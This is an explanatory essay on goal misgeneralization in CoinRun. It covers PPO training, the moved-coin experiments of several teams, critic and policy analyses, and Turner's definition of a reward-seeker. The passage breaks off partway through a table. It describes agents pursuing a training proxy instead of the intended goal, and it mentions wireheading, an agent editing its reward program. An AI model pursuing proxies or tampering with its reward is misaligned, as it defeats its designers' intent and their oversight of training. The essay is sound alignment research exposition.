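# CoinRun agents that run past a moved coin, and whether this shows that they never valued reward

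## What is CoinRun, and what would it mean for an agent to value reward?

CoinRun is a simple platform game that researchers at OpenAI built in 2018 for experiments in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from a numerical score called reward. The player's character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play these levels and then moved the coin. The agents mostly ran past it to the end of the level. The result now figures in a dispute over whether training on reward produces agents that want reward or agents that want things that happened to come with it.

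### The game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) describes the rules of CoinRun. The character starts at the far left of the level and the coin is at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles between them. Touching an obstacle kills the character immediately. Collecting the coin earns a fixed positive reward, and nothing else in the game earns reward. The level ends when the character dies, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The average run lasts 100 steps, according to *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the OpenAI post that announced the game.

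A program generates each CoinRun level from a number called a seed. The program picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles occur. There are about four billion seeds, so an agent won't run out of new levels during training.

The supply of levels was the point of the exercise. Cobbe and colleagues wanted to measure how far agents learn to play and how far they merely memorize the levels they train on. With 100 training levels, one of their networks solved 99% of those levels and only 67% of levels it had never met. With 16,000 training levels, the same kind of network solved about 98% of both. A well-trained CoinRun agent therefore has a skill that carries over to unfamiliar terrain. But the coin lay at the far right in all of these levels, the familiar and the unfamiliar. (Nothing about platform games requires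 this. The same researchers also made a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, with several coins scattered at random.)

A year later, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) made CoinRun the first of sixteen procedurally generated games in Procgen Benchmark, which they released in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Langosco and colleagues adapted this version of CoinRun. The game's obstacles are stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms. At every time step the agent receives a 64×64-pixel colour image and chooses one of 15 actions.

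An agent can often reach the coin in CoinRun without seeing the game. For the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with the picture masked out to find the score an agent can get trivially. On CoinRun, the blind agent averaged about 5 out of a possible 10. The coin gives a reward of 10 and nothing else gives any, so the agent must have reached the coin in roughly half of its runs. Presumably it kept going right and jumped a lot.

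### How the agent learns

The policy, or actor, is the part of the network that chooses actions. It takes in the current picture and gives each of the 15 actions a probability. The program draws one action according to those probabilities, advances the game by a step, and computes the reward for that step. This number, the reward signal, is 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise in the experiments of Langosco and colleagues. In the standard model that Murphy describes in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the environment, not the agent, sends the signal. An episode is one run of a level from start to end.

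Rewards that come later count for less. For each time step $t$ the program wants the return, the sum of all rewards from there on, with each further step of delay shrinking a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The CoinRun experiments used a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.999$, so a coin 100 steps away counts for about 9.0 instead of 10, and a coin 500 steps away for about 6.1. Cobbe and colleagues chose this mild discount because a perfect player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. At 0.99, a common setting, the coin at 500 steps would count for less than 0.1 and would add little to the value of actions early in a long level. Even the mild discount favours speed, since a coin is worth more the sooner the agent reaches it.

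Training uses the reward to change the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A successful episode contains perhaps a hundred actions but only one reward, at the end, so the program has to determine which actions helped. The CoinRun experiments did this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO relies on a second part of the network, the critic, which receives the same image as the policy and predicts how much discounted reward is still to come. In the agents of Langosco and colleagues, the policy and the critic shared image-processing layers but had separate outputs.

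Training goes in rounds. The policy first plays 256 steps in each of many copies of the game at once. For every step the program then compares what happened with what the critic had predicted:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction before the action and $V(s_{t+1})$ its prediction afterwards. Suppose the critic's output is 8 just before a jump and 9 just after it, with no reward in between. Then $\delta$ is about +0.99, meaning that the jump turned out better than predicted. If the jump ends on a saw, no reward can follow, and $\delta$ is −8. If the character touches the coin when the prediction already stood at 9.8, $\delta$ is a mere +0.2. PPO blends these differences over the steps that follow an action into a single estimate, the advantage $\hat{A}_t$, and in the basic form of such methods the program moves the weights in the direction

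$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t$$

The first factor is the change in the weights $\theta$ that would make the action $a_t$ more probable when that picture comes up again. This change is multiplied by the advantage, so a positive advantage makes the action more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and a large one of either sign produces a large change. The program also corrects the critic towards what happened, and then the next round begins.

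PPO adds to older methods a limit on the incentive to change the policy in each round of training. Once a round has changed an action's probability by about 20% in the direction the advantage favours, changing it further no longer increases the objective that PPO maximises. When Schulman and colleagues tested the method without any such limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, its average score was lower than that of an untrained, random policy because it did very badly on one task.

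Throughout this loop, the policy receives only a picture as input, never the reward. The training program uses the reward to calculate a change to the weights, and the reward affects the policy only through that change.

The CoinRun agents also have no memory. Langosco and colleagues did not give the network components that carry information from one step to the next, or show it several recent pictures at once as a short substitute. Each action therefore depends only on the current picture and the network's weights, which hold anything the agent keeps from earlier episodes. Jumping well requires knowing one's own speed, which a still picture does not show. The 2018 version of the game painted the speed into a corner of the picture, but the Procgen version does not. Still, Cobbe and colleagues found that networks without memory did about as well as networks with it across Procgen's standard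 games.

After training, researchers test the agent on new levels without adjusting it further. The policy chooses the actions as before, and the critic plays no part. The program can still compute rewards, but researchers now use them only to measure how well the agent is doing.

### Signal, coin and wall

Langosco and colleagues trained their standard CoinRun agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, or roughly two million episodes if they lasted about as long as in OpenAI's original game. In every level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. So the same three events occurred together at the end of every successful run: the character reached the end of the level, it touched the coin, and the program computed a reward of 10.

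The reward signal, the coin and the end of the level are easy to confuse when all three are called "reward", and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them. The reward signal is a number inside the training program. The coin is an object in the game, a patch of pixels that the network can learn to recognize. The end of the level is a place marked by a wall, and it would be there without any coin.

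The game's code gives a reward of 10 for touching the coin, and the level generator puts the coin at the wall. A programmer can change either rule without changing the other.

Other things also coincided with reward. The agent had been moving right, and a tall wall had come into view. These are correlates of reward, as are the coin and the end of the level. A correlate is a proxy if an agent pursues it instead of what its designers intended, which in CoinRun was the coin. On the training levels, agents that pursued the coin, the wall, or the reward number itself could all have earned identical scores, provided the last had somehow learned where the number came from.

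### Two senses of valuing reward

Textbooks often state the training problem as though it were the agent's goal. Murphy, for instance, writes that the agent's goal is to choose a policy that maximizes the sum of expected rewards. This is a standard and harmless way to describe the problem that the training method is meant to solve, but it leaves open whether the trained network has any goal, and if so which one.

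The word "value" can be misleading here too. In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the return expected from it, so a critic that outputs 9 for an image is predicting a return of 9. Whether an agent values something in the ordinary sense depends on what it would choose, and in CoinRun the policy selects the actions.

"The agent values reward" can mean two things. It may mean that the agent wants the signal itself, a high number from the program, and that the coin matters to it only as a way of getting one. Or it may mean that the agent wants whatever the reward function scores. The reward function is the rule that turns events in the game into numbers, and in CoinRun it scores touching the coin. Langosco and colleagues have this second meaning in mind when they warn that training a model on an objective does not guarantee that the model will pursue that objective rather than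 some proxy for it.

Suppose a programmer changes the rule so that the coin gives no reward and touching a saw gives 10, and suppose the agent understands the change. An agent that wants the reward signal would head for the saws, while one that wants what the old rule rewarded would keep collecting coins and get no reward. If the agents could edit the program, the first would also have a motive to set its reward to 10 directly, a kind of tampering that researchers call wireheading, but the second would not. As long as the rule stays the same and nobody can tamper with it, the two agents may be impossible to tell apart.

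The AI researcher Alex Turner defines wanting the reward signal in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task done over the task done without reward. A plainer name for such an agent is reward-seeker. Turner's example is pizza. Eating pizza normally brings reward, so someone who eats a lot of pizza might be after either. A reward-seeker would rather get the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza without getting the reward.

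Under this definition, a CoinRun agent that values reward would rather receive a reward of 10 from the program without touching the coin than touch the coin and receive 0. A high score is not enough to meet the definition, because an agent could collect every coin, earn the maximum, and still choose the coin over the reward.

Turner's definition depends only on an agent's choices. He notes that an agent can satisfy it without explicitly representing reward or searching for ways to get it. The definition can therefore be applied to a small network whose inner workings nobody fully understands, though someone has to find or construct a situation in which pursuing reward and doing the task lead to different choices. In 2023 Turner added a note that limits the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust a policy directly from experience and do not learn a model of the world to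 plan with. He names PPO as one of them, so the CoinRun agents fall within the essay's scope.

The definition is also demanding. An agent that liked the reward signal a little and coins more would choose the coin, so it would not count as a reward-seeker, but it would be odd to say that it did not value reward at all. An agent with no consistent preference would not count either. "This agent is not a reward-seeker" is therefore a weaker claim than "this agent never valued reward", and the CoinRun result has been used to support the stronger one. The disputed claim is that agents that run to the end of the level when the coin is elsewhere show that they never valued reward, only things that accompanied it in training.

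## What did the agents do when the coin was moved?

The moved-coin experiment was run by a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which people work in teams on AI safety problems. The team posted its results online in 2021 and published a revised paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. It first called the result an "objective robustness failure" and later renamed it goal misgeneralization. Both names refer to a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues something other than the intended goal, and so scores low reward. Alignment researchers had discussed such failures for some years without having an example. The team produced them in CoinRun, two mazes, and a game with keys and chests.

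### The test

Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent can misgeneralize its goal only if the training levels are varied enough for it to learn skills that carry over to new ones, and if some proxy matches the intended goal in training but later diverges from it. CoinRun meets both conditions almost without modification. It generates varied levels and always places the coin at the right-hand end, so reaching that end is a proxy for getting the coin.

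The agents had the standard training of 200 million steps of PPO on 100,000 levels. One run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor. The team repeated the training with different random seeds and got the same behaviour.

For the test, the team had the generator put the coin at a random place that the character could reach. The reward rule did not change. The agents had only ever seen coins at the wall, and they did not learn any further during the test.

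In training, an agent that reached the wall also touched the coin, which ended the episode. When the coin is moved, reaching the wall does not end the episode. An agent that plays well and gets there without the coin still has several hundred of its 1,000 steps left, which is plenty of time to walk back.

Langosco and colleagues report that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely" and proceeds to the end of the level. They conclude that it had learned to "move right" rather than to "move to the coin". They add that moving right appears to be the easier goal to learn.

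### Wrong goal or lack of skill

An agent may score low on moved-coin levels because it has stopped playing well, as agents often do in unfamiliar conditions, so a low score alone doesn't show that it is pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this kind of capability failure in their conference talk slides by changing the contrast of the agent's input image.

Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization compares two explanations of a run $\tau$, the sequence of situations and actions in it. Either the agent is pursuing some goal, or it is a "device", a set of responses with no goal behind them. There are many possible goals and many possible devices, so the definition averages over each:

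$$A(\tau) = \sum_{R} w_R\,P(\tau \mid R) \qquad\qquad D(\tau) = \sum_{d} v_d\,P(\tau \mid d)$$

Here $R$ is a possible goal, written as a reward function, and $d$ is a possible device. $P(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability of the run if the agent pursues $R$, and $P(\tau \mid d)$ is its probability if the agent is the device $d$. The weights $w_R$ and $v_d$ express how plausible each goal and each device is before the run is observed. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new conditions but $A$ is still larger than $D$ on average. Its behaviour then looks more like the pursuit of a goal than like a set of goalless responses, but the goal isn't the one that the reward function rewards.

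Langosco and colleagues calculated these probabilities for a toy world of 20 by 20 squares, where they could list every place an agent might be heading for. For CoinRun they counted outcomes instead. They called a run a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck before reaching the coin or the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization if it reached the end without getting the coin.

The capability failures come from levels like those the agent trained on, while the cases of goal misgeneralization come from levels where the coin was moved. The two rates therefore come from different sets of runs, and neither includes runs in which the agent dies early on a moved-coin level.

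### How many coins an indifferent agent collects

An agent that runs to the right-hand end of a level passes the coin's horizontal position on the way. It misses the coin only if it passes above or below it, for instance in mid-jump or on another platform. So an agent that doesn't pursue coins will still collect many of them.

Suppose that an agent that can't see the coin plays 100 levels (these figures are invented). It dies before reaching the coin or the end in 10 levels, runs into the coin by accident in 50, and passes the coin and reaches the wall in 40. By the outcome count, this agent misgeneralizes in only 40% of levels, even though it is completely indifferent to the coin. A 40% rate in a trained agent therefore wouldn't be evidence that it partly wants the coin. We could conclude that the coin attracts the agent only if the rate were well below 40%.

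Langosco and colleagues included a coin-ignoring baseline. They measured how often an agent would capture the coin if it were invisible, and used this to derive a base rate for what they call a "fully misgeneralizing" policy. Their description is a little loose, because it mentions a rate of capturing the coin, but the comparison is with a rate of missing it and makes sense only if the baseline is also a rate of missing.

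On that reading, the result fits poorly with the claim that the agent ignores the coin completely. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than the baseline. If seeing the coin made no difference, the two rates should have been about equal.

One explanation is that the coin does attract the agent a little. A random position will sometimes be close to the end wall, where the scene resembles the training levels, and the agent may go for the coin only there. The misgeneralization rate alone can't distinguish this from a second explanation, which involves no attraction. The rate counts only runs in which the agent reaches the end, so if a coin in a strange place confuses the agent and makes it die or get stuck more often, the rate falls even though the agent collects no extra coins.

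### A count over 50,000 levels

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated Langosco and colleagues' experiment. They trained a standard agent with the same number of levels and steps, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them.

Armstrong and colleagues asked whether the agent was aiming for the coin or getting it in passing. For comparison, they wrote a very simple player that switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. It doesn't use the picture, so it can't aim for anything, but it still got the coin in 55.50% of levels.

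The trained agent therefore did better by 3.63 percentage points. Over 50,000 levels, the random choice of levels would account for a few tenths of a point at most, so the difference is real for this agent, though another training run might give a somewhat different one. Armstrong and colleagues say it is plausible that the agent gets the extra coins because it survives better. It has learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck, so it gets further through the level and passes more coins.

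They then watched the agent play, and it kept moving past the coin instead of seeking it out. In one level, the agent reaches the right-hand wall and keeps jumping against it while the coin is in plain view behind the agent. This example is in some ways better evidence than the percentages, because the agent has time left and no more level to run through, yet it doesn't turn round.

Armstrong and colleagues also built an agent that does go for the coin, using a proprietary algorithm called ACE, and it is useful as a yardstick. After further training on moved-coin levels, with a human choosing between two guesses about what the reward was for, it collected 71.70% of the coins. An agent that wants coins thus beat the simple player by 16.20 points, and the standard agent covered less than a quarter of that distance. (The ACE agent may also have become better at surviving, in which case the yardstick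 is a bit too long.)

The simple player isn't an ideal comparison because it differs from the trained agent in how long it survives and which route it takes, as well as in what it responds to. A trained agent that jumps over more of the terrain might pass over coins that a clumsier player bumps into. Better survival would then add coins while the different route subtracted some, and the gap of 3.63 points would be the net result of two larger effects. The agent could be mildly attracted to the coin or not attracted to it at all.

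The percentages also don't match the earlier graph. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the one Langosco and colleagues published. A member of the original team confirmed to them that it had used a different baseline, and agreed that the new scoring method was reasonable.

### The same agent with an invisible coin

A cleaner comparison would keep the agent and its skills the same and change only whether it can see the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues made this comparison at DeepMind in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Rohin Shah had advised the AI Safety Camp team on the original project, but the DeepMind study used different agents and a different training method.

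They used V-MPO, another algorithm that improves a policy from its own recent experience, and trained on nearly 100 million levels instead of 100,000. Their network also had an LSTM, a type of memory. They trained ten agents from different random starting points, kept the best-scoring version of each, and ran it for 1,000 episodes.

The experimenters moved the coin by choosing a horizontal position in the level and dropping the coin from there until it landed on something solid. When the coin was in the middle of the level, agents that had trained with it at the end ran on to the end, typically ignoring it, and scored low. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind then made the coin invisible, and the agents earned nearly the same reward as when they could see it. The team infers that the agents earned their reward by hitting the coin by chance on their way to the end.

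The comparison between visible and invisible coins is the best evidence that the coin hardly affected where these agents went. The results barely differed between the two conditions. An agent's ability to survive and its jumping habits are the same whether or not the coin is visible, so neither could explain a difference. With ten agents and 1,000 episodes each, a gap of several percentage points would probably have shown up.

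The DeepMind result also bears on the discrepancy in the original paper. If a visible coin had strongly attracted agents in general that were trained with the coin at the end of the level, it should have attracted the DeepMind agents too. The attraction may still be weak, or it may depend on the training method or the coin's exact position. The two teams placed their coins by different rules, and their networks differed in more than memory.

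The AI Safety Camp team also tested one agent it hadn't trained, a CoinRun agent that Jacob Hilton and colleagues had published with *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), a study of what the network responds to in the picture. In that study the network seemed to attach value to the coin, so there was reason to think this agent might pursue the coin when it was moved. Like the other agents, it ran to the end of the level and ignored the moved coin unless it happened to run into it.

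In this check, the agent faced other changes besides the coin's new position. Hilton and colleagues had trained it on the older version of CoinRun, with the speed display in the picture, but the moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version, which lacked that display. The agent still reached the end, so the missing display evidently didn't ruin its play.

### What "ignores the coin" can mean

"Ignores the coin" can only mean that the agent would have taken more or less the same route without the coin. It can't mean that the agent rarely gets the coin, since the standard agent of Armstrong and colleagues got it in well over half of the levels. The claim seems to be nearly true of the DeepMind agents. It is true of the typical run for the agents of Langosco and colleagues, but saying that they "completely" ignore the coin is too strong unless something other than attraction explains why they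 missed fewer coins than the baseline.

The published averages combine all coin positions, so they also can't show that the coin has no effect at any of them. An agent might approach coins near the end wall and avoid coins in mid-level, and its average could still be close to the baseline.

An agent that runs past the coin may still detect it. Its network can respond to the coin without that response changing which action the policy chooses. For example, the critic may give the coin some weight even though it gives more to the end wall.

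The agent may also be unable to go back for a coin it has passed. During training the coin was always ahead, so the agent never had to turn round and fetch it. An agent without memory also can't keep track of a coin that has gone out of view. Lack of memory can't be the full explanation, because the DeepMind agents had memory and the agent at the wall had the coin in view, but lack of practice might be part of it.

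Under the definition of Langosco and colleagues, an agent can misgeneralize its goal even if it can't do the intended task in the new conditions. Shah and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that ability. They count an agent as capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well with only a little tuning, compared with the training needed to learn it from scratch.

The ACE agent gives some indication of how much tuning that takes. It trained on moved-coin levels for 100,000 steps, one two-thousandth of the standard agent's 200 million, and then went back for the coin in the situation where the standard agent kept jumping at the wall. Its network is slightly different, since it receives the last two pictures and a record of its own action. Still, the standard agent could probably have learned quickly to go back for a coin behind it, but nothing in its training had rewarded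 it for doing so.

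## What was the agent pursuing, if anything?

If the coin hardly affected the agents' route, something else kept them going to the right-hand end of the level. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) described it in two ways in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the paper on the moved coin. In one passage they wrote that the agent had learned to reach the far right end of the level, and in another that it had learned to move right. On an ordinary level both descriptions predict the same run. But only the first names a destination, and an agent that wants to be there has what it wants once it arrives.

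Koch and colleagues used a modest definition of a goal, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we explain a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Under this definition, a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps us predict what it does, even if the network contains no representation of the goal. They ruled out one trivial way of meeting the definition. Any policy perfectly pursues a reward function invented to give 1 for exactly the actions the policy takes and 0 for all others, but describing the policy this way doesn't help us predict anything we didn't already know.

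For the 2022 version of the paper, Lee Sharkey, a co-author, examined the trained network more closely with Langosco's help. They tested the critic and the policy separately and found that the two had learned different things.

### What the critic responded to

Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 pictures from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. It predicted a lot of reward for pictures from the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

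On the training levels, the end wall is a good predictor of reward. For an agent that nearly always succeeds, the prediction depends mainly on how many steps remain (about 8.2 if the coin is 200 steps away and 9.8 if it is 20 steps away), and also on how many obstacles could still kill the character. The wall is informative about both, because little terrain is left when it comes into view. The coin is always beside the wall, so it adds no further information. A critic that responds only to the wall will therefore make the same predictions in training as one that responds only to the coin, and training doesn't favor either. Their predictions can differ greatly on other levels. When a level has no coin, the correct prediction is 0, and the critic was wrong by most of the 10 points.

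In an earlier forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr (Jack Koch) and Langosco (2021) plotted the critic's output over one complete run on a moved-coin level. They thought it plausible, though not certain, that the output reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall. A commenter, adamShimi, asked whether they had tried other runs. The 950 pictures are a much better sample than this single run, and they show at most a small reaction to the coin.

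The critic only forecasts reward, so to find out what the agent does about the wall, one has to test the policy.

### A wall that the agent could run through

Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the character could pass through it, and the policy ran straight through in all 114 cases. It kept going even though the critic's estimate of future reward peaked just before the wall.

The policy did not stop at the wall in any of the 114 trials. If it had a 3% chance of stopping each time, this would happen only about one time in thirty.

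The policy and the critic can conflict like this because the policy doesn't use the critic's output to select actions. Training adjusts their outputs by different rules, and afterwards nothing ensures that the policy's actions lead to images to which the critic assigns a high value.

The critic and the policy also have different jobs. The critic predicts reward, so the sight of the wall matters a lot to it, because the wall means that the reward is close. The policy chooses actions, and the wall changes almost nothing about which action is best. Before the wall comes into view, the best action is usually to go right, and afterwards it is still to go right, because the coin is there. A policy that ignores the wall loses no reward in training.

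The wall test thus favours "move right" over "reach the wall" as a description of the policy. In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco suggested that the policy and critic had both learned to favour "the proxy objective" over the coin. The wall test suggests that there were two proxies, the wall for the critic and a direction for the policy. Armstrong and colleagues described a run in which the agent kept jumping against an ordinary end wall. This also fits a policy of moving right, because an agent that only wanted to be at the wall would have had no reason to go on jumping.

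But the test is less decisive than the score of 114 out of 114 suggests. In training, the episode ended when the agent touched the coin at the wall, so the agent never learned what to do after arriving. If it was aiming for the wall, it might reach it and then carry on as before, because training had given it no other behaviour for that situation. Going through the wall rules out a policy that has learned to stay at the wall, and one that heads for wherever the critic's output is highest. It doesn't quite rule out a policy that has learned only to get to the wall. "Move right" is more likely because it explains the same runs with fewer assumptions.

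### What the attribution maps show

Sharkey also made attribution maps, pictures that show which parts of the game image the critic's output depends on. For each pixel, the program calculates how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{\partial V(s)}{\partial s_{ij}}$$

Here $V(s)$ is the critic's output for the picture $s$, and $s_{ij}$ is the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. The program averages the result over the three colours, divides the map by its largest value, and blurs it slightly so that a human can read it. Blue marks pixels that raise the output, and red marks pixels that lower it.

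On both training and moved-coin levels, the maps showed large attribution at the end wall, but only occasionally at the coin, the enemies and the saws.

The signs on the maps often made little sense. For example, a saw, which can only hurt the agent, sometimes appeared to raise the critic's output. Langosco and colleagues therefore disregarded the signs and used only the sizes. They write that one can tell from the maps alone only that the end wall appears more important than the coin, and that the coin "might nevertheless also be somewhat important" for the critic's output.

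There are further reasons to be cautious about the maps. Each map measures the effect of a tiny change in a pixel's colour, so it may not predict the effect of removing a coin, which is a much larger change. Because each map is divided by its own largest value, one can compare the wall with the coin within a picture, but not the coin in one picture with the coin in another. The maps also concern only the critic, and a policy can respond strongly to something that hardly affects the critic, or the reverse, as with the wall. The maps agree with the 950 pictures, but I would rely mostly on the pictures, because the coin was either present or absent in them.

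### A coin feature in an older agent

An earlier study of a CoinRun agent seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a part of the network that responded to coins and usually raised the critic's output.

"Understanding RL Vision" studied an agent that had trained for about two billion steps, ten times as long as the agents in the moved-coin paper, and failed only about one level in 200. It examined the third of the agent's five convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns. It grouped the activity there into a small number of features and found the bits of game image to which each feature responded most strongly. One feature responded to saws, others to enemies, and one to coins.

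To measure how much each feature contributed to the critic's output, they used a method called integrated gradients:

$$\text{attribution} = \left(\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\,d\alpha\right) \odot a$$

In this formula $a$ is the layer's activity for a given picture, $F$ is the rest of the network, which computes the critic's output from that activity, and $\odot$ multiplies each entry of one list by the matching entry of the other. The method increases the activity gradually from zero to its actual level and adds up the effect on the output along the way. The contributions sum to the difference between the critic's actual output and its output when the layer's activity is zero, so the method accounts for large changes as well as tiny ones.

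The coin usually contributed positively to the critic's estimate of success. In one run, that estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step. Hilton and colleagues traced the jump to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, that the network had mistaken for a coin. So something that only looked like a coin could raise the critic's estimate, though slightly and without affecting what the agent did.

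The difference between the studies may arise because training doesn't determine how much the coin and the wall each contribute to a prediction. Hilton and colleagues give a toy example in which the critic's output should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the long wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The predictions are the same as long as the coin and wall appear together. Two networks could therefore play equally well but weight the coin and wall quite differently, and in the moved-coin paper's network, nearly all of the increase may have come from the wall.

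The coin's surroundings seem to matter as well. jbkjr and Langosco ran the agent from the 2020 study on moved-coin levels and applied the same tools. The coin generally no longer made a positive contribution. When they computed new features from these runs, no single feature picked out coins any more, and several responded to coins together with saws or coloured ground. They called the results "somewhat inconclusive" and said that the network was somehow sensitive to the coin, but that it wasn't clear how.

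Jacob Hilton replied in a comment under the post that he had no doubt the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level rather than the coin, but he saw several problems with the analysis of the features. One was the switch to the Procgen version of the game, without the speed display. This made the images less familiar to the network than jbkjr and Langosco may have realised, and could explain some of the change in the coin's contribution.

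Hilton next pointed out that they had used the moved-coin levels both to choose the most important features and to measure what those features contributed. If the coin feature contributed less on these levels, it might have dropped off the list of important features while remaining in the network. He suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and measuring their contributions on moved-coin levels.

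He also said that a smaller contribution could arise because the early layers respond less to a coin in an odd place, or because the later layers make less use of that response. He guessed that it was a mixture of both. He warned against reading too much into the sample images for each feature, because they show only the most extreme cases. A feature that gives coins a small weight might still have coins in most of its samples.

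A detail from the 2020 study makes it plausible that the network's later layers help explain why the agent doesn't go back for a coin it has passed. The game keeps the character in the centre of the picture, and the coin was always ahead of it during training. Coins therefore never appeared in the left half of the picture, which is where a coin is once the agent has passed it. Convolutional layers apply the same pattern detectors across the whole picture, so they may well respond to a coin on the left. But the layers after them had never received such a response, so they had no chance to learn to connect it with reward or with any action.

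None of this shows whether the coin feature affected the policy. In the network of Hilton and colleagues, the critic's prediction and the scores for the nine actions all come from the same 512 numbers in the previous layer, but each output has its own weights for them, so the coin could raise the prediction without changing the choice of action. Editing the network to make it blind to the coin feature would test this. When Hilton and colleagues did this for the saw feature, the share of levels in which a saw killed the agent rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. They made a similar edit for enemies moving left, but not for coins.

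Even the edit for saws was incomplete. When the saws were invisible in the game itself, they killed the unedited agent in 32.20% of levels, so the network must have had other ways of detecting saws besides the edited feature. The same may be true of coins. The DeepMind study's comparison of visible and invisible coins is better evidence about the policy, since it doesn't depend on finding the right feature.

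### Is moving right a goal at all?

A more radical objection is that the agent had no goal at all, whether the coin, the wall or a direction. A policy can press right in most frames and jump when a saw is near without pursuing anything. If the agent was only a policy of this kind, it valued neither reward nor the correlates of reward.

Langosco and colleagues answer this objection by defining goal misgeneralization so that it applies only to goal-directed policies. To qualify, a policy must produce runs whose probability if the policy pursues a goal, $A(\tau)$, is on average higher than their probability if it is a device, $D(\tau)$.

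*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) contrasts two ways of describing a system. One can describe it as a device, by listing what it does in response to each input, or as an agent, by naming a goal and assuming that the system does whatever serves that goal. The better description is the one that predicts the behaviour without being complicated.

Their examples show that the comparison can go either way. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but then we would have to explain why it wants to get there along a parabola, and Newton's laws are simpler. A thermostat is borderline, because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go, is easier to describe by its goal. It chooses moves purely by reaction, without looking ahead, but a full description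 of its reactions would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its play well.

Like the last example, the CoinRun agent reacts to one picture at a time, but that alone doesn't make it a device under this definition.

To turn the idea into numbers, one needs the probability of a path given a goal. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and slips with probability $\varepsilon$. They don't know how clumsy the agent is, so they average over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1:

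$$P(\tau \mid R) = \int_0^1 \prod_{t} \pi_{R,\varepsilon}(a_t \mid s_t)\, d\varepsilon$$

Here $\pi_{R,\varepsilon}(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that an agent with goal $R$ and clumsiness $\varepsilon$ takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. For example, a path might have ten steps, with four possible moves at each step and only one that is best for the goal. If all ten steps are the best ones, the integral is 1/11, or about 0.09. With one wrong step, it is 1/330, or about 0.003. A system that chose every move at random would take any particular path with a probability of about one in a million. Compared with random choice, a goal therefore scores very high on a path that serves it without error, and still fairly high on a path with a few mistakes.

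The average over all goals on the list gives $A(\tau)$, and a similar average over devices gives $D(\tau)$. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{A(\tau)}{A(\tau) + D(\tau)}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each of the four possible goals was to reach a different balloon. The devices could respond only to what was directly in front of them and to their own last move.

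| Path of the triangle | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 0.00 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 1.00 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 1.00 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

Orseau and colleagues remark that a triangle that turns at walls seems to lose its agency once we describe it by the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" instead of saying that it wants to avoid walls. This is their closest example to CoinRun, where "move right, and jump if something is in the way" looks like a rule of the same kind.

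The CoinRun agent does more than go right and jump, though. The agent that Cobbe and colleagues trained without a picture reached the coin in about half of its runs on ordinary levels, while the agent in the 2020 study failed in only one of 200. A goal, such as getting as far right as possible without dying, could explain the difference, and so could a longer list of reactions to saws, enemies and chasms. The goal is the shorter description, but the list may be more accurate about when the agent fails.

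### The test in the grid

Laurent Orseau himself ran the experiment in the toy world of 20 by 20 squares, the only place where Langosco and colleagues computed the two quantities. It compared four kinds of path, each starting from a random square:

| Kind of path | What the path does | Where the intended goal is |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary success | Takes the shortest route to a fixed square | On the fixed square |
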